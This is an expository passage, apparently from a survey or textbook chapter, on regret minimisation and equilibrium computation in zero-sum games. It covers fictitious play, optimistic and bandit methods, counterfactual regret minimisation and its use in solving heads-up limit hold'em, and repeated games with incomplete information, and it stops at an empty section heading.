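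Daskalakis and Pan's *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted the version of the conjecture that allows any choice among tied best responses. In their game, each player chooses one of $n$ actions, and the maximiser wins 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Ties are common in this game, and breaking them unfavourably can keep the gap at order $t^{-1/n}$. The construction is inductive and repeatedly embeds a slow run of the game with $n-1$ actions in a run of the game with $n$.

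This left open whether the conjecture holds for a fixed tie-breaking rule. Wang disproved that version with a ten-action game in which no ties occur after the first round. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a while and then moves to the next, undoing earlier progress. The gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every integer $k \ge 2$. For each $k$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions on which the gap of fictitious play shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first round. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean. For $k = 8$, the game has 76 actions, and cutting the gap by a factor of ten takes $10^8$ times as many rounds.

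With suitable tie-breaking, fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-1/2}$ in some classes of games, including the game that Daskalakis and Pan used. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) surveys variants of the method, including a continuous-time version, in which players adjust constantly, that converges at rate $1/t$. When a game has several equilibria, the players' average strategies may not settle on a single one. According to *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026), in some games no tie-breaking rule makes them do so.

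### Faster rates when players see every payoff

Hedge's guarantee allows for an opponent who changes abruptly. When both players use a smooth learning rule, each one's strategy changes only a little from round to round, so the latest payoffs are a good prediction of the next ones. Optimistic Hedge exploits this by counting the latest payoffs twice:

$$x_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \Big[\sum_{s \le t} g_s(i) + g_t(i)\Big]\Big).$$

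If both players use it with a suitable constant learning rate, their regrets stay below a constant multiple of $\ln(mn)$ however long they play. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the game's value therefore shrinks as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

Tsuchiya proved in November 2026 that this is the best possible rate for deterministic learning algorithms, up to a constant factor when both players have the same number of actions. The proof builds the payoff matrix while the algorithms run. Each round adds a term that leaves earlier feedback unchanged, so the algorithms would have played the same way on the finished matrix. In that matrix, one row earns 0 against every column, while every mixture the maximiser played loses 1/3 against the same column. The sum of the players' regrets therefore grows by at least 1/3 per round. Each round eliminates about half of the candidate rows and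 columns, so the construction lasts for a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the smaller number of actions.

An algorithm that only has to output a good pair of strategies at the end can beat $1/T$, because its play along the way does not matter. The usual measure of its work is the number of matrix-vector products, each of which gives the payoff of every row against one mixture of columns and of every column against one mixture of rows. The following counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

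| Method | Products for a gap of $\varepsilon$ | At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge and related methods | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | $10^6$ |
| Algorithm of 2025 | $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | 215,000 |
| Algorithm of 2026 | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ | 10,000 |

The count of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ matrix-vector products stood for two decades until *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) reduced it with the algorithm of 2025. The method solves a series of easier games, each with a penalty for moving far from the current strategies. A product that does not help solve the current game must give new information about the matrix, and that information is limited. The same researchers reached $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026), which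 matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound by Guy Kornowski and Ohad Shamir for deterministic algorithms. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford caution that fewer products do not necessarily mean a shorter running time, because the algorithm does other work between them.

### Logarithmic regret in an unknown game

When a player sees only the payoff of the action played, worst-case regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even in simple matrix games. Recent work achieves lower regret by comparing the learner with a lower benchmark than the best action in hindsight. One such benchmark is the value of the game, which an expert who knew the matrix could guarantee. The shortfall from this value is called Nash regret, and it does not measure how well the learner exploits a weak opponent.

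Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, use the pure lower value, which is the most that a player can guarantee without randomising. If the game has no pure saddle point, this is below the value by some amount $\delta$. A bandit algorithm with $m$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1 falls short of the value by at most $8\sqrt{mT} + 2$ in total, so it falls short of the lower benchmark by at most

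$$8\sqrt{mT} - \delta T + 2 \;\le\; \frac{16m}{\delta} + 2 ,$$

however long it plays. In the matrix with rows $(6,2)$ and $(4,8)$ the pure lower value is 4 and the value is 5. After rescaling the payoffs, $\delta$ is 1/3 and the bound is 98, which is 294 in the original units. A learner who knows nothing about the game therefore never ends up more than 294 behind a player who secures 4 per round, even against an opponent who reacts to every move. When the game has a strict pure saddle point, in which any unilateral deviation makes the deviating player worse off, the pure lower value is the value itself. The shortfall then grows only as $\ln T$.

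Mixed equilibria are harder, because the learner has to balance several actions while estimating their payoffs. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, showed that a learner who also sees the opponent's action can keep Nash regret below $C(A)\ln^2(eT)$ in every finite game, where $C(A)$ depends only on the matrix. Arnab Maiti and colleagues had proved this the year before, but only for games with two actions per player. They had also shown that the obvious method, playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix, can have Nash regret of order $\sqrt T$.

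The main obstacle is that the opponent chooses which columns the learner sees and can keep some of them rare. Zhang's algorithm assigns the highest possible payoff to entries until it has enough data on them, which makes them attractive to play. Near the estimated equilibrium, it then shifts its mixture in response to the opponent's columns. If the opponent favours some columns for long, these shifts earn more than the value of the game, and the surplus offsets the loss from estimation.

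This result is consistent with the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ because that bound concerns regret against the best arm in hindsight. The constant $C(A)$ can be very large when the matrix is close to one with a different equilibrium, so for a short run the ordinary $\sqrt T$ bounds may be more informative. If the player cannot see the opponent's actions, Nash regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even in some games with two actions per player.

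### Does the last strategy converge?

The theorem on regret concerns average strategies, which can be inconvenient to compute. For example, there is no simple way to average a strategy stored in a neural network with its earlier versions. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its current strategies approach equilibrium. Regret matching did not have this property in the example above.

With full information, the last iterate can converge at least as fast as the average. Suitable optimistic methods give a last-iterate gap of order $1/t$ in every game, and for a fixed game the gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. *The Harder Path* (2026) contrasts this faster rate with the $1/T$ rate of the average.

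Bandit feedback reverses the comparison between the average strategy and the last one. The average reaches a gap of order $t^{-1/2}$, but Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 that the last strategy can guarantee no better than $t^{-1/4}$ if the players do not communicate. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of $10^8$ rounds with the last strategy, compared with $10^4$ with the average. The first algorithms with guarantees for the last strategy, from 2023, achieved $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

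Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, achieved a last-iterate convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every round and not just near a horizon fixed in advance. Importance-weighted estimates become very noisy when an action's probability approaches zero, so their algorithm adds a penalty of $-\sum_i \ln x(i)$, which grows without limit as any probability $x(i)$ approaches zero. The penalty also biases the strategies towards uniform play, so the algorithm gradually weakens it, slowly enough to control the noise and quickly enough for the bias to disappear. The method achieves the same rate in games with several moves and hidden information, provided that the players have perfect recall.

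## Counterfactual regret minimisation and the solution of limit hold'em

Regret matching could in principle solve poker by treating each complete strategy as one action, but all except the smallest poker games have far too many strategies for this. In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a player can instead run a separate small regret matcher at every information set. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), needs a suitable definition of regret at a single information set.

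### Counterfactual values

Fix a strategy for each player. The probability of reaching a node $h$ is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way there. Split it into the player's own share $\pi_i(h)$ and the share $\pi_{-i}(h)$ that comes from the opponent and chance. The counterfactual value of one of the player's information sets $I$ is

$$v(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u(h),$$

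where $u(h)$ is the player's expected payoff from $h$ onwards. Let $v(I,a)$ be the same quantity if the player takes action $a$ at $I$ and otherwise keeps to the same strategy. The counterfactual regret of $a$ in one round is $v(I,a) - v(I)$, and $R^T(I,a)$ is its sum over $T$ rounds.

The value is counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching $I$, as if the player had done everything possible to get there. A player who currently avoids an information set therefore still learns what to do there. The opponent's contribution must be kept because it determines how likely each hidden card is.

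### Why small local regrets are enough

Let $R_i^T$ be the player's total regret, measured against the best complete strategy in hindsight. The theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues states that

$$R_i^T \;\le\; \sum_{I} \max\Big\{0,\; \max_a R^T(I,a)\Big\},$$

where the sum runs over the player's own information sets.

To prove it, compare the current strategy $\sigma$ with any fixed alternative $\sigma'$, and write $v'$ for the counterfactual values when the player uses $\sigma'$. Switching to $\sigma'$ from $I$ onwards changes the value by

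$$v'(I) - v(I) = \sum_a \sigma'(I,a) \Big[\, v(I,a) - v(I) + \sum_{J} \big(v'(J) - v(J)\big) \Big],$$

where $J$ runs over the player's next information sets after taking $a$ at $I$. The first difference is the gain from changing only the action at $I$. The later gains simply add up, because counterfactual values do not contain the player's own probabilities. Applying the formula again to each $J$, and so on to the end of the game, and then summing over all rounds gives

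$$\text{total gain from } \sigma' = \sum_I \pi_i'(I) \sum_a \sigma'(I,a)\, R^T(I,a),$$

where $\pi_i'(I)$ is the player's own probability of reaching $I$ under $\sigma'$. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, uses the same identity. The inner sum is a weighted average of regrets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and $\pi_i'(I)$ lies between 0 and 1. The theorem follows.

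If no two payoffs in the game differ by more than $L$, and the player has $N$ information sets with at most $A$ actions each, regret matching keeps the player's average regret after $T$ rounds below $LN\sqrt{A}/\sqrt{T}$. By the averaging theorem, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium as $T$ grows.

This bound is very pessimistic. In Kuhn poker it is $4 \times 6 \times \sqrt2/\sqrt T$, about $34/\sqrt T$. Every counterfactual value includes the probability of 1/3 that the player receives the card in question, and accounting for this alone reduces the bound to about $11/\sqrt T$. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018) took this reasoning further in *Lazy-CFR* and proved that the local regrets cannot all be large at once. In most games their bound grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of information sets, whereas the original bound grows in proportion to that number.

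### The algorithm line by line

1. For every information set $I$ and action $a$, set a regret total $R(I,a)$ and a strategy total $s(I,a)$ to zero.
2. At every information set, choose each action with probability proportional to its regret total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose uniformly.
3. Walk down the game tree, multiplying probabilities, to find how likely each player makes each node. Walk back up, adding payoffs, to find $v(I,a)$ and $v(I)$.
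4. Add $v(I,a) - v(I)$ to $R(I,a)$.
5. Add the player's own probability of reaching $I$ and then taking $a$ to $s(I,a)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $T$ rounds. Then return the strategy that takes each action with probability $s(I,a)/\sum_b s(I,b)$.

Step 5 averages the realisation probabilities of the sequence form, because averaging action probabilities at each information set would give a different strategy. The algorithm stores two numbers per action and no payoff matrix.

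### One update in Kuhn poker

In the first iteration, both players choose uniformly at random. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the first player has either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and the first player bets half the time, so each of the two nodes has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 at both nodes, so its counterfactual value is $-\frac16$. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its value is 0. The uniform strategy has value $-\frac1{12}$. The regrets are therefore $+\frac1{12}$ for calling and $-\frac1{12}$ for folding, and in the next iteration the second player always calls a bet with the queen.

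The first player has also updated. Betting beats checking with all three cards against an opponent who acts at random, so the first player always bets in the second round. Both nodes now have weight 1/6. Folding is worth $-\frac13$, while calling and the current strategy are both worth 0.

| Second player, queen, facing a bet | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of calling | 1/2 | 1 |
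| Value of folding | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Value of calling | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the current strategy | −1/12 | 0 |
| Regret total for folding | −1/12 | −5/12 |
| Regret total for calling | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The average strategy after two rounds calls with probability 3/4, still far from the equilibrium probability of 1/3. If the first player now stops bluffing and bets only the king, folding gains 1/6 per round over calling. But the total regret for folding must rise from −5/12 to above zero before the second player folds at all, so the second player calls for three more rounds.

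### Sampling

Every round of the basic algorithm visits the whole game tree. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this by drawing the cards at random in each round and updating only the information sets that could arise with those cards. In 2009 Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the idea to also sample the players' actions. Their Monte Carlo CFR divides each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it, as the bandit algorithm Exp3 does, so the estimated regrets are correct on average. The rounds are noisier, so the algorithm needs more of them, but each takes far less computation. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Monte Carlo CFR is the most popular sampling method for games whose trees are too large to traverse.

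### Abstraction and its failures

Sampling saves time but not memory, so for years researchers solved a smaller game in place of hold'em. A bet abstraction removes some betting options. Early programs, for example, allowed only three bets per round or replaced all first-round decisions with a fixed rule. A card abstraction groups similar hands into buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

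Zinkevich and colleagues kept all the betting of limit hold'em but grouped hands by the expected square of their chance of winning once all the cards are out. Squaring gives higher scores to hands whose prospects are uncertain. A hand certain to end with a 50% chance scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to turn out unbeatable or worthless scores 0.5. They divided the hands into ten buckets before the first shared cards and split each bucket into ten in every later round of betting. This cut the number of information sets from $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ to 57 million. Two billion sampled iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy was exploitable for 2.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb) within the simplified game, compared with 750 mbb for a player who folds every hand.

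In 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, by Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, first made it possible to measure how such strategies would fare against a best response in the full game. Their method follows each sequence of public cards and bets only once and handles all of a player's possible hands together. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, in the extended version by Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), gives the results for successive programs from the University of Alberta. The last column shows how much each program lost in matches against Cepheus, which later solved the game.

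| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

The programs lost little in matches, but a best response could have won between 4 and 23 times as much against them. The 2009 program had a much finer abstraction than its predecessor and did slightly better against Cepheus, but it was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the abstraction in separate fragments, a technique with no guarantee for the abstraction as a whole.

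A finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy even when the simplified game is solved exactly, as Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed on Leduc poker in 2009. An equilibrium of the simplified game protects a player only against opponents limited to that same game. Suppose a player has a cautious option, which always earns 0, and a bold one, which earns 1 against one reply and loses 10 against another. An abstraction that omits both the bold option and the damaging reply yields the cautious strategy, which is safe. A finer abstraction that adds only the bold option yields the bold strategy, and an opponent in the full game can then win 10.

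If only the player's own options are simplified and the opponent is left unrestricted, giving the player more options cannot make the strategy more exploitable, because the calculation already accounts for every reply. CFR-BR does this by training the simplified player against a best response in the full game. With the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, it had about a third of the exploitability, so most of the earlier program's weakness came from simplifying the opponent.

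### CFR+ and the full game

Solving limit hold'em without abstraction meant dealing with $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ information sets, a thousand times more than anyone had handled. The breakthrough was CFR+, a variant that Oskari Tammelin published in 2014. It differs from CFR in three ways:

- It resets every negative regret total to zero after each round.
- It gives later rounds more weight in the average, with weight $t$ for round $t$.
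- The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the strategy that the first has just computed.

In the Kuhn poker example, the total for folding after two rounds would be 0 instead of −5/12, and the second player would begin to fold after one round in which folding did better. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, proved that the method also has small regret against a benchmark that can occasionally change its action. They suggest this may help explain its success, since the best reply keeps changing in self-play.

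The worst-case guarantee of CFR+ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, like that of CFR, but in practice its error usually falls at a rate closer to $1/T$. At that rate, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many.

In January 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that CFR+ had essentially solved the two-player game. At four bytes per number, the regrets and strategies would have filled 262 terabytes. The researchers rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them, which reduced the regrets to 11 terabytes and the average strategy to 6. They split the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each round covered the whole game without sampling and took about an hour. The 1,579 rounds took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on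 one core.

The exploitability of the final strategy, averaged over the two seats, is 0.986 mbb. The researchers chose 1 mbb as the threshold for "essentially solved" by imagining an opponent who plays a best response without error for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over this lifetime has a standard deviation of

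$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00064 \text{ big blinds}.$$

The usual 95% test requires a result 1.64 standard deviations above zero, which is 1.05 mbb per hand. An opponent who wins 0.986 mbb per hand on average would not reliably pass it, and would have about a 6% chance of being behind at the end. This threshold is based on the number of hands a human could play, and a computer that played a billion hands would very probably detect its advantage.

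The calculation also settled the old question of whether the dealer has an advantage. The dealer's strategy guarantees an average of at least 87.7 mbb per hand, and the other player's strategy holds the dealer to at most 89.7 mbb. The game's value to the dealer lies between these figures, or about one big blind every 11 hands. The gap between the two figures is twice the exploitability, apart from rounding.

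Under this strategy, the dealer almost never opens by just calling, which agrees with conventional wisdom. The dealer also almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, although strong human players do so with many hands. The other player folds less often than most people do.

After publication, visitors to a website played 3.6 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues also ranked the 821 most active players on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top-ranked fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent, so a strategy that is not designed to exploit opponents' mistakes can still win by a large margin.

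### Discounted, predictive and neural versions

Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, shrinks old regrets so that early mistakes count for less. In their recommended setting, negative regret totals halve after every iteration, and positive totals shrink by a factor that approaches 1 over time. This treatment of negative totals is a compromise between CFR, which keeps them in full, and CFR+, which resets them to zero.

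Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm introduced Predictive CFR+ in 2021, applying the idea behind Optimistic Hedge. When the algorithm chooses its next strategy, it counts the latest regrets a second time as a forecast of the next ones, then removes the forecast from the totals once the strategy is chosen. It is the fastest method on most test games, though not on those based on poker. It is also the solver in Obscuro, the first program to play better than any human at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach.

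Neural versions replace the table of regrets with a network that estimates them from a description of the situation. The network generalises across similar hands, so nobody has to design an abstraction by hand, but errors in its estimates affect every later round. Earlier neural methods approximated only basic CFR or a version that weights round $t$ by $t$, according to *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), which applies the discounted and predictive updates to networks.

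Graphics processors have also made the tables faster to update. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) recasts the traversal of the game tree as a series of matrix operations. On a graphics processor, the resulting program runs up to 10,000 times as fast as the standard versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games.

### Why practice outran the proofs

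Methods with a guaranteed rate of $1/T$ have existed since the early 2000s, but on large games they were slower than CFR+ and its successors, whose guarantees were only $1/\sqrt T$. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, attribute much of the difference to the scale invariance of regret matching, which behaves the same if all payoffs are multiplied by 1,000. The earlier $1/T$ methods need a learning rate that suits the size of the payoffs. No single rate suits every information set in a large game, because one that the opponent reaches once in a million hands has counterfactual regrets about a million times smaller than those at the start of the game.

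The same aggressiveness explains why the guarantee was hard to improve. The total of the positive regrets acts as a brake. If two actions have regrets of 10 each and one gains 0.5, its probability rises from 50% to 51%. If they have regrets of 0.1 each, the same gain raises it to 86%. In predictive CFR+ the totals can shrink, after which the strategy swings widely and the opponent's forecasts fail. Farina and colleagues found in 2023 that this happens in the matrix game

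$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

on which the simultaneous version converges only at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, although the game has just three actions per player and a value of 1/4.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by preventing the vector of positive regrets from ever getting shorter. Before using a forecast, their method shifts all the regrets by a common amount, chosen to keep the vector's length the same. The average strategies then converge at rate $1/T$ with no learning rate to tune. However, each update had to evaluate the game twice, and the players had to move simultaneously. In October 2026 Sullins and Kash removed both restrictions in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*. They showed that as the regrets grow, each player's strategy changes less, which makes the other's forecasts more accurate.

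For CFR, both results require an equilibrium in which each player's own actions leave all of that player's information sets reachable. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium, in which the first player bets the jack with probability 0.1 and the king with probability 0.3, and so sometimes checks each card. In hold'em the condition fails if in every equilibrium a player always folds some hand early, because that player then never reaches the later decisions with that hand. The hidden constants also depend on the smallest probability that a player's own actions give to reaching one of their information sets, which can be tiny.

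Updating in turn is the other habit that theory has struggled to explain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, put the usual speed-up at a factor of 10 to 100. In a matrix game $A$, the second player responds to $x_{t+1}$ while the first responded to $y_t$. Adding up the two players' regrets gives

$$\text{gap between upper and lower bound} = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\text{sum of regrets} - \sum_{t=1}^T (x_{t+1} - x_t)^{\top} A\, y_t \Big].$$

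The last sum measures how much each of the first player's updates improves the payoff against $y_t$. With plain regret matching, with or without flooring, this sum is never negative, so for given regrets alternation can only help. Predictive methods lack this guarantee because each new strategy also discards the previous forecast, which can lower the payoff against $y_t$. For these methods, small regrets alone therefore don't prove convergence.

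A popular explanation for the benefit of alternation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect forecast. Li and Huang tested this on a family of games with two actions per player by giving the second player the opponent's new strategy in two ways. Alternation adds the information permanently to the regret totals, while the predictive version uses it once and discards it. The predictive version's final gap was 5 to 154 times as large as alternation's, with a median of 29. This rules out the simplest form of the explanation, but they did not find a complete replacement.

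In November 2026 Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues gave a general way of analysing alternating methods in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*. They proved a convergence rate of $1/T$ in matrix games for a predictive method that counts the latest regrets one and a half times instead of twice. With this change, the strategies themselves, and not just their averages, converge to a single equilibrium. They proved for one game that this happens when the players update in turn but not when they update simultaneously. On 15 test games with hidden information, the new method usually reached a given accuracy faster than alternating predictive CFR+. The proof does not cover those games, and the alternating predictive method that counts the latest regrets twice still has no general guarantee, even for matrix games.

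| Method | What it changes | Proven rate for the average strategies |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| CFR+ | floors regrets, favours later rounds, updates in turn | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Discounted CFR | shrinks old regrets | $1/\sqrt T$ |
| Predictive CFR+ | counts the latest regrets twice | $1/\sqrt T$ with simultaneous updates, none in turn |
| Zhang and colleagues; Sullins and Kash | keep the regrets from shrinking | $1/T$ if the equilibrium reaches every information set |
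| Nguyen and colleagues | count the latest regrets one and a half times | $1/T$ in matrix games |

Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on all the games they tried. In their experiments, the last strategies of several methods approached equilibrium much faster than any of these rates, with the error falling by a roughly constant factor per round. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) explains this for matrix games with a single equilibrium and simultaneous updates, but not yet for games with hidden information or for players who update in turn. A proof for those cases would matter in practice, because a solver that could rely on its last strategy would not need to store the average, which takes up half of CFR's memory.

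## Values that depend on beliefs: unseen evaders and no-limit poker

CFR had to work on all of limit hold'em at once because the value of a poker situation depends on what the players believe about each other's cards. A belief is a probability distribution over what a player cannot see. If the state includes the players' beliefs, a game with hidden information has a value function, and a solver can work on one part of the game at a time. Programs used this approach to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em.

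### A thief who knows more than the guard

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the theory in the 1960s with games in which only one player knows the payoffs. Suppose a thief knows which of two houses contains the valuables. The guard knows only that it is house 1 with probability $p$. Every night the thief visits one house and the guard watches one. The thief, who is the maximiser, gains 1 by visiting the right house while the guard is at the other. Each then learns where the other went, but the guard never learns whether the thief gained anything. With rows for visiting house 1 or 2 and columns for watching house 2 or 1, the two possible matrices are

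$$G^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses these matrices to show the informed player's dilemma. When $p = 1/2$, a thief who goes to the correct house gains 1/2 on average the first night, since the guard has to guess. From then on the guard watches that house, so the thief's long-run average is 0.

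A thief who ignores the information plays the average matrix, which has $p$ and $1-p$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its value is $p(1-p)$, so when $p = 1/2$ the thief earns 1/4 per night by tossing a fair coin. If both players know that the game lasts $T$ nights, the thief can toss the coin every night but the last, then go to the right house, and average $1/4 + 1/(4T)$ per night. Over ten nights that thief averages 0.275, while a thief who uses the information at once averages 0.05.

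In a long game, the guard can hold the thief's average gain to about 1/4. If the thief visits house 1 on a share $x$ of the nights and the guard independently watches it on the same share, the thief's average gain is $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4, wherever the valuables are. The guard does not know $x$ in advance, but David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956 shows how to achieve the same bound in the long run by reacting to past visits.

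### The concavification theorem

In the general version, chance picks a state $k$ with probability $p_k$ and tells only the maximiser. The players then repeat the matrix game $G^k$ and observe each other's actions. Let $u(p)$ be the value of the average matrix $\sum_k p_k G^k$, which is what the maximiser can earn per stage without revealing anything. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is

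$$\operatorname{cav} u(p) = \max \Big\{ \sum_s \lambda_s\, u(p_s) \;:\; \sum_s \lambda_s\, p_s = p,\ \ \lambda_s \ge 0,\ \ \sum_s \lambda_s = 1 \Big\}.$$

The function $\operatorname{cav} u$ is the smallest concave function that is at least $u$ everywhere. In the thief's game, $u(p) = p(1-p)$ is already concave, so the thief should reveal nothing.

In another of Renault's examples, the informed player should reveal part of the truth:

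$$G^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ the third column of the average matrix contains only zeros, so hiding the information earns 0. Revealing it also earns 0, because each matrix has a column of zeros. The maximiser does better by picking one row at random and playing it for ever, choosing the top row with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. An opponent who sees the top row then assigns probability 3/4 to state 1, and the top row of the average matrix for that belief is $(3, 1, 1)$, which guarantees 1. After the bottom row, the belief is 1/4 and that row also guarantees 1, so the maximiser earns 1 per stage. The function $u(p) = \min(4p,\, 4-4p,\, |4p-2|)$ has peaks of height 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, and $\operatorname{cav} u$ is flat between them.

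This strategy works for any splitting of the belief. To move the opponent's belief from $p$ to $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, the informed player sends signal $s$ with probability $\lambda_s p_s^k / p^k$ in state $k$, where $p^k$ and $p_s^k$ are the probabilities of state $k$ under $p$ and $p_s$. The player's actions serve as the signals. The maximiser can therefore secure $\operatorname{cav} u(p)$.

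The proof that the maximiser cannot get more starts from the fact that a belief cannot be expected to move in a known direction. The average of tomorrow's belief is today's belief. The expected squares of all its movements therefore add up to at most $p_k(1-p_k)$ for each state, and after a while the belief hardly moves. An informed player who hardly moves the belief is playing almost independently of the state, and cannot earn much more than $u$ at the current belief. If no payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the value of the game with $T$ stages satisfies

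$$v_T(p) \;\le\; \operatorname{cav} u(p) + \frac{M}{\sqrt T} \sum_k \sqrt{p_k (1-p_k)} .$$

In the thief's game at $p = 1/2$, the last term is $1/\sqrt T$, so over 10,000 nights the thief can average at most 0.26.

The uninformed player in this argument updates beliefs with Bayes's rule, which requires knowing the informed player's strategy. The argument still bounds the value of a game of fixed length, because the minimax theorem lets the uninformed player choose second. In a game of unknown length, the uninformed player can repeat a strategy that is optimal for some fixed length $T$, forgetting everything after each block of length $T$.

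The theorem describes the optimal strategies but not how to compute them, and Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) gave the first algorithms for doing so. The result also depends on the payoff being a long-run average. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) replaced the average with other payoffs that depend only on the distant future. The informed player can still secure exactly the concavified value, but the game may have no value, because the uninformed player may be unable to hold the payoff to that level.

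If each player has private information, the state is a pair of beliefs $(p, q)$. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that the values of longer and longer games still converge. As Laraki and Sorin explain, the limit $\phi$ is the only solution of

$$\phi = \operatorname*{cav}_p \min\{\phi, u\}, \qquad \phi = \operatorname*{vex}_q \max\{\phi, u\},$$

where $\operatorname{vex}$ gives the largest convex function that is nowhere above its argument.

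### A Shapley equation for beliefs

With beliefs as states, the Shapley equation applies again. In the one-sided game, let $x^k_i$ be the probability that the maximiser plays row $i$ in state $k$, and let $\bar x_i = \sum_k p_k x^k_i$. After row $i$ the belief in state $k$ becomes $p_k x^k_i / \bar x_i$. Write $p(i)$ for this new belief. If $v(p)$ is the discounted value, scaled so that the stage weights add up to 1, then

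$$v(p) = \max_x \min_j \Big[ (1-\gamma) \sum_{k,i} p_k\, x^k_i\, G^k_{ij} + \gamma \sum_i \bar x_i\, v\big(p(i)\big) \Big].$$

The first term rewards using the information, and the second charges for revealing it.

Laraki and Sorin warn that this equation describes an auxiliary game in which the players announce their mixtures at every stage. The auxiliary game has the same value as the real one, but the real opponent does not announce a mixture, so a player cannot simply compute the new belief and continue from it. Poker programs face the same difficulty.

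### Searching for an evader

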